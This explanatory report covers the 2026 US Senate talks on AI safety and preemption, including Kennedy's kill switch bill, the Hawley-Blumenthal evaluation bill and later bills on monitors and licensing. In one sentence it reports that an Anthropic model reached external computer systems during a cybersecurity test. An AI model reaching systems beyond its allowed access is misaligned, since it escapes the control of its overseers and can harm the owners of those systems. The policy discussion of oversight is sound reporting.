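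Preemption was still part of the Senate's AI safety talks when Everett and Gold reported on them in September. Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators' draft would override state AI laws. But by early December, the three main bills on advanced AI all left stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" in *The strongest AI bills yet*. One was a revised bill from Trahan, who had proposed the three-year preemption six months before.

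None of the 2026 preemption proposals had become law by then, and the White House's deadline was less than a month away. The executive order remained the administration's main tool against state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on November 29 that the Electronic Privacy Information Center had contested every federal preemption move since the previous December.

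## AI safety bills in the Senate in 2026

Preemption bills settle which level of government may regulate AI. AI safety bills place duties on the developers of advanced models, such as testing a model before release, reporting accidents or keeping the means to shut it down. Congress can pass either kind alone or combine them in one bill. The main Senate draft of 2026 combined them, so its negotiators had to settle both the old argument over state laws and a new one over safety rules.

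Everett and Gold published two exclusives about the Senate's safety bills, on September 16 and September 29. Both articles dealt mainly with whether the Senate could act before the November midterms. Gold had covered the main negotiations earlier in September, alone and with another colleague, Nicholas Wu.

### The September negotiations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic in early September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." The next day, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached external computer systems during a cybersecurity test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

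On September 10, Gold reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The negotiators were Cruz, Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to IAPP, Gold's sources considered the bill the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the midterms, and they said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated it. Coxon had resigned only days earlier, so if a bill was nearly ready, the resignation may have sped up the talks but could hardly have started them.

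After about a day of optimism, Gold (2026) reported on September 11 in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed over how far the legislation should go, although their bill was still the most likely route to action that year. Three days later, Gold and Wu (2026) wrote in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the talks could advance that week. The sources who expected a quick introduction were wrong. People close to a negotiation often have a reason to make it sound nearly finished, since that puts pressure on the others.

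Stan, citing Reuters, described a draft with two main safety provisions. One would place a duty of care on AI companies, generally a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. The other would let the federal government block the release of unsafe models. A company is usually held liable for breaching a duty of care after someone has been hurt, while blocking a release can prevent the harm if officials recognize the danger in time.

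According to Gold and Wu, OpenAI was the AI company most supportive of the talks, and IAPP reported that OpenAI was lobbying Congress publicly and privately. Advocacy groups wanted more than the companies had offered. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Thune and Schumer with their minimum terms. They wanted mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies," and they wanted states to keep the right to go further than Congress.

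The reported draft would have only partly met these terms. A power to block models is binding, but under a duty of care, companies and courts must work out what counts as reasonable unless the law defines it. The draft's override of state laws conflicted with the groups' last demand.

### Kennedy's kill switch

Everett and Gold opened their September 16 article by calling the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut," then described the senators who were trying anyway. Kennedy planned to ask that day for unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring AI companies to have a "kill switch," a way to shut down an out-of-control AI system. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) gives the bill's name as the AI Emergency Button Act.

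Under Kennedy's bill, companies would control the switch. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that a House bill by Ted Lieu, the California Democrat, would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The difference matters most when a company and the government disagree about the danger. Kennedy's bill would help a company that wanted to stop its own model, but it would not by itself force a reluctant company to act.

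That limit may have made the bill easier for Republicans to accept. Kennedy told Everett and Gold it was the only idea that seemed doable in the near term. A broader AI bill would be impossible, he said, "certainly, before the midterms; likely, during the ..."

The attempt failed the same evening. Touchberry (2026) called it the latest in a series of failed attempts to advance AI legislation in the *Washington Examiner* article *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul, a Kentucky Republican, told reporters the next day that regulating an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor would be "crazy." He wanted Congress to hear from people in the industry and debate the regulatory structure first, according to *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), a Fox News report on the website of WFMD, a Maryland radio station.

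Paul objected partly on procedural grounds, since Kennedy's request would have bypassed committee hearings. A supporter could answer that Congress had already had years to hold them. WFMD reported that Schumer had met with lawmakers and technology executives three years earlier to outline a plan for AI, and that Congress had added no guardrails since.

Kennedy told Fox News Digital, "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything." His remark is better evidence that Paul was not alone in opposing the bill than a single objection, which doesn't show how many senators opposed it. Lau and colleagues counted two AI safety bills that Republican senators blocked their colleagues from fast-tracking that month.

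### Hawley and Blumenthal

The September 16 exclusive also covers an effort by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. On September 15, Solender (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

This was most likely the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Fortune (2026) had listed in August among the bipartisan proposals for overseeing advanced AI. Senator Hawley's office announced in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that the bill would set up a risk evaluation program in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced AI would have to submit information about a system to the department before deploying it. The program would track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers.

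The bill, unlike Kennedy's, would give the government information before a system reaches the public. A kill switch is useful only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. Pre-deployment evaluation could catch some problems earlier, but a bad result has little effect unless someone has the power to act on it.

In headlines from the same week, Solender at Axios described a "rare bipartisan moment", while Everett and Gold at Semafor described a closing window. Both descriptions were reasonable, because senators from different parties were alarmed by the same warnings but had few working days left before the election and several competing bills. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) counted three bills, by Kennedy, Hawley and Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc reported that senators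 expected none of them to advance.

Members of Congress also disagreed within their own parties. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, but that members of each party were "all over the map." Paul's objection to Kennedy's bill, hours after that article appeared, was an example of this division within parties. AI bills also stalled in the House, though at a later stage. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

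### Why the Cruz-Klobuchar talks stalled

On September 29, Everett and Gold reported that the Commerce Committee talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election, and it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill by then. Cruz told Semafor that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill."

Other reporting supports this account. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote on October 9 that the bill, which they attributed to Thune and Klobuchar, appeared to be far from a deal. They cited a September 23 Axios article, so signs of trouble were public six days before the Semafor exclusive. Everett and Gold added that both lead negotiators had confirmed the committee would not act before the election.

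In his statement, Cruz didn't explain what the two sides disagreed about. Gold's September 11 article suggests that one issue was the strength of the safety rules. Preemption of state laws was probably another. Hashim and Irwin reported that many Democrats considered a House bill called the FRONTIER Act a nonstarter because it would preempt state laws, as the Senate draft would too. Some supporters of preemption were just as firm. The policy analyst Adam Thierer wrote in October that there would be "no compromise" unless Cantwell got serious about preempting state regulation of advanced models.

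Cruz also had little visible support from the president for a binding safety law. Trump had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier in September, according to Lau and colleagues, and the White House preferred to let the industry police itself. On the day the second exclusive appeared, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on the safety of advanced models. The accord committed the companies to internal controls, oversight teams and outside auditors, with an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

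Senators who opposed legislation could now point to the accord as an alternative. The groups that had written to Thune and Schumer had already answered that argument in their letter. They called the companies' recent voluntary commitments a step forward but said the commitments would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

A crowded calendar doesn't fully explain the failure either. Nichols (2026), in *GOP's lost week*, reported that Republican leaders had kept the Senate in Washington longer than expected that month. The main result was a bipartisan package on college sports. Senators could still make deals across party lines so close to an election, but Cruz and Klobuchar had not agreed on an AI bill to offer them.

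### What the midterms changed

Everett and Gold's articles left open the possibility of a markup in the lame-duck session. Hashim and Irwin reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would use the session to "ram through a bill of their choosing," perhaps the Thune-Klobuchar bill or the FRONTIER Act. The risk was smaller than that phrase implies, because the 53 Republicans still needed at least seven votes from the other side to end debate. They might have gained some of those votes through a deal with Klobuchar, but they did not have one.

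Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January, when Cruz will lose the power to schedule Commerce Committee markups. Hashim and Irwin had written before the election that Cantwell would chair the committee if Democrats won the Senate. In October, Cantwell published a framework with six principles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). It called for the government and independent experts to provide "constant oversight" of the most advanced models, and it did not discuss preemption.

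By December 4, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI before it, according to Hashim and colleagues. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The Cruz-Klobuchar bill was not among them, which suggests the negotiators had still not produced a text, though several weeks of the lame-duck session remained.

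Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding bill. It relies on independent organizations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Obernolte sponsored and introduced in July, placed heavier duties on larger developers. Those duties included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones.

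The MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff of California, is the only Senate bill of the three. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with testing done by independent organizations. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that Congress should require it by law.

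The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It is a discussion draft by House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and House Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they were deployed, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues wrote that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Their main criticism was that most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

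These bills are far more ambitious than Kennedy's. The election probably made their sponsors more confident, but the ideas came before it. Schiff argued for monitors two months before the election, and in early October Beyer and Jacobs previewed their bill, which included an "emergency switch" that the government would control. The election mainly changed who will decide which bills get a hearing and a markup.

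Democrats will still need some Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump can veto a bill. The stronger bills had lost Republican support. The original FRONTIER Act had backers from both parties, but Obernolte had not formally signed on to the revised version, although Trahan said the two were still talking. Maloy was the only Republican behind any of the three bills.

Meanwhile, the Super Intelligence Force, a group the White House unveiled in October, gave developers of advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Kennedy had correctly predicted that a broad AI bill would not pass before the midterms. He also had doubts about the lame-duck session, and as of December 4, none of the three bills had become law.
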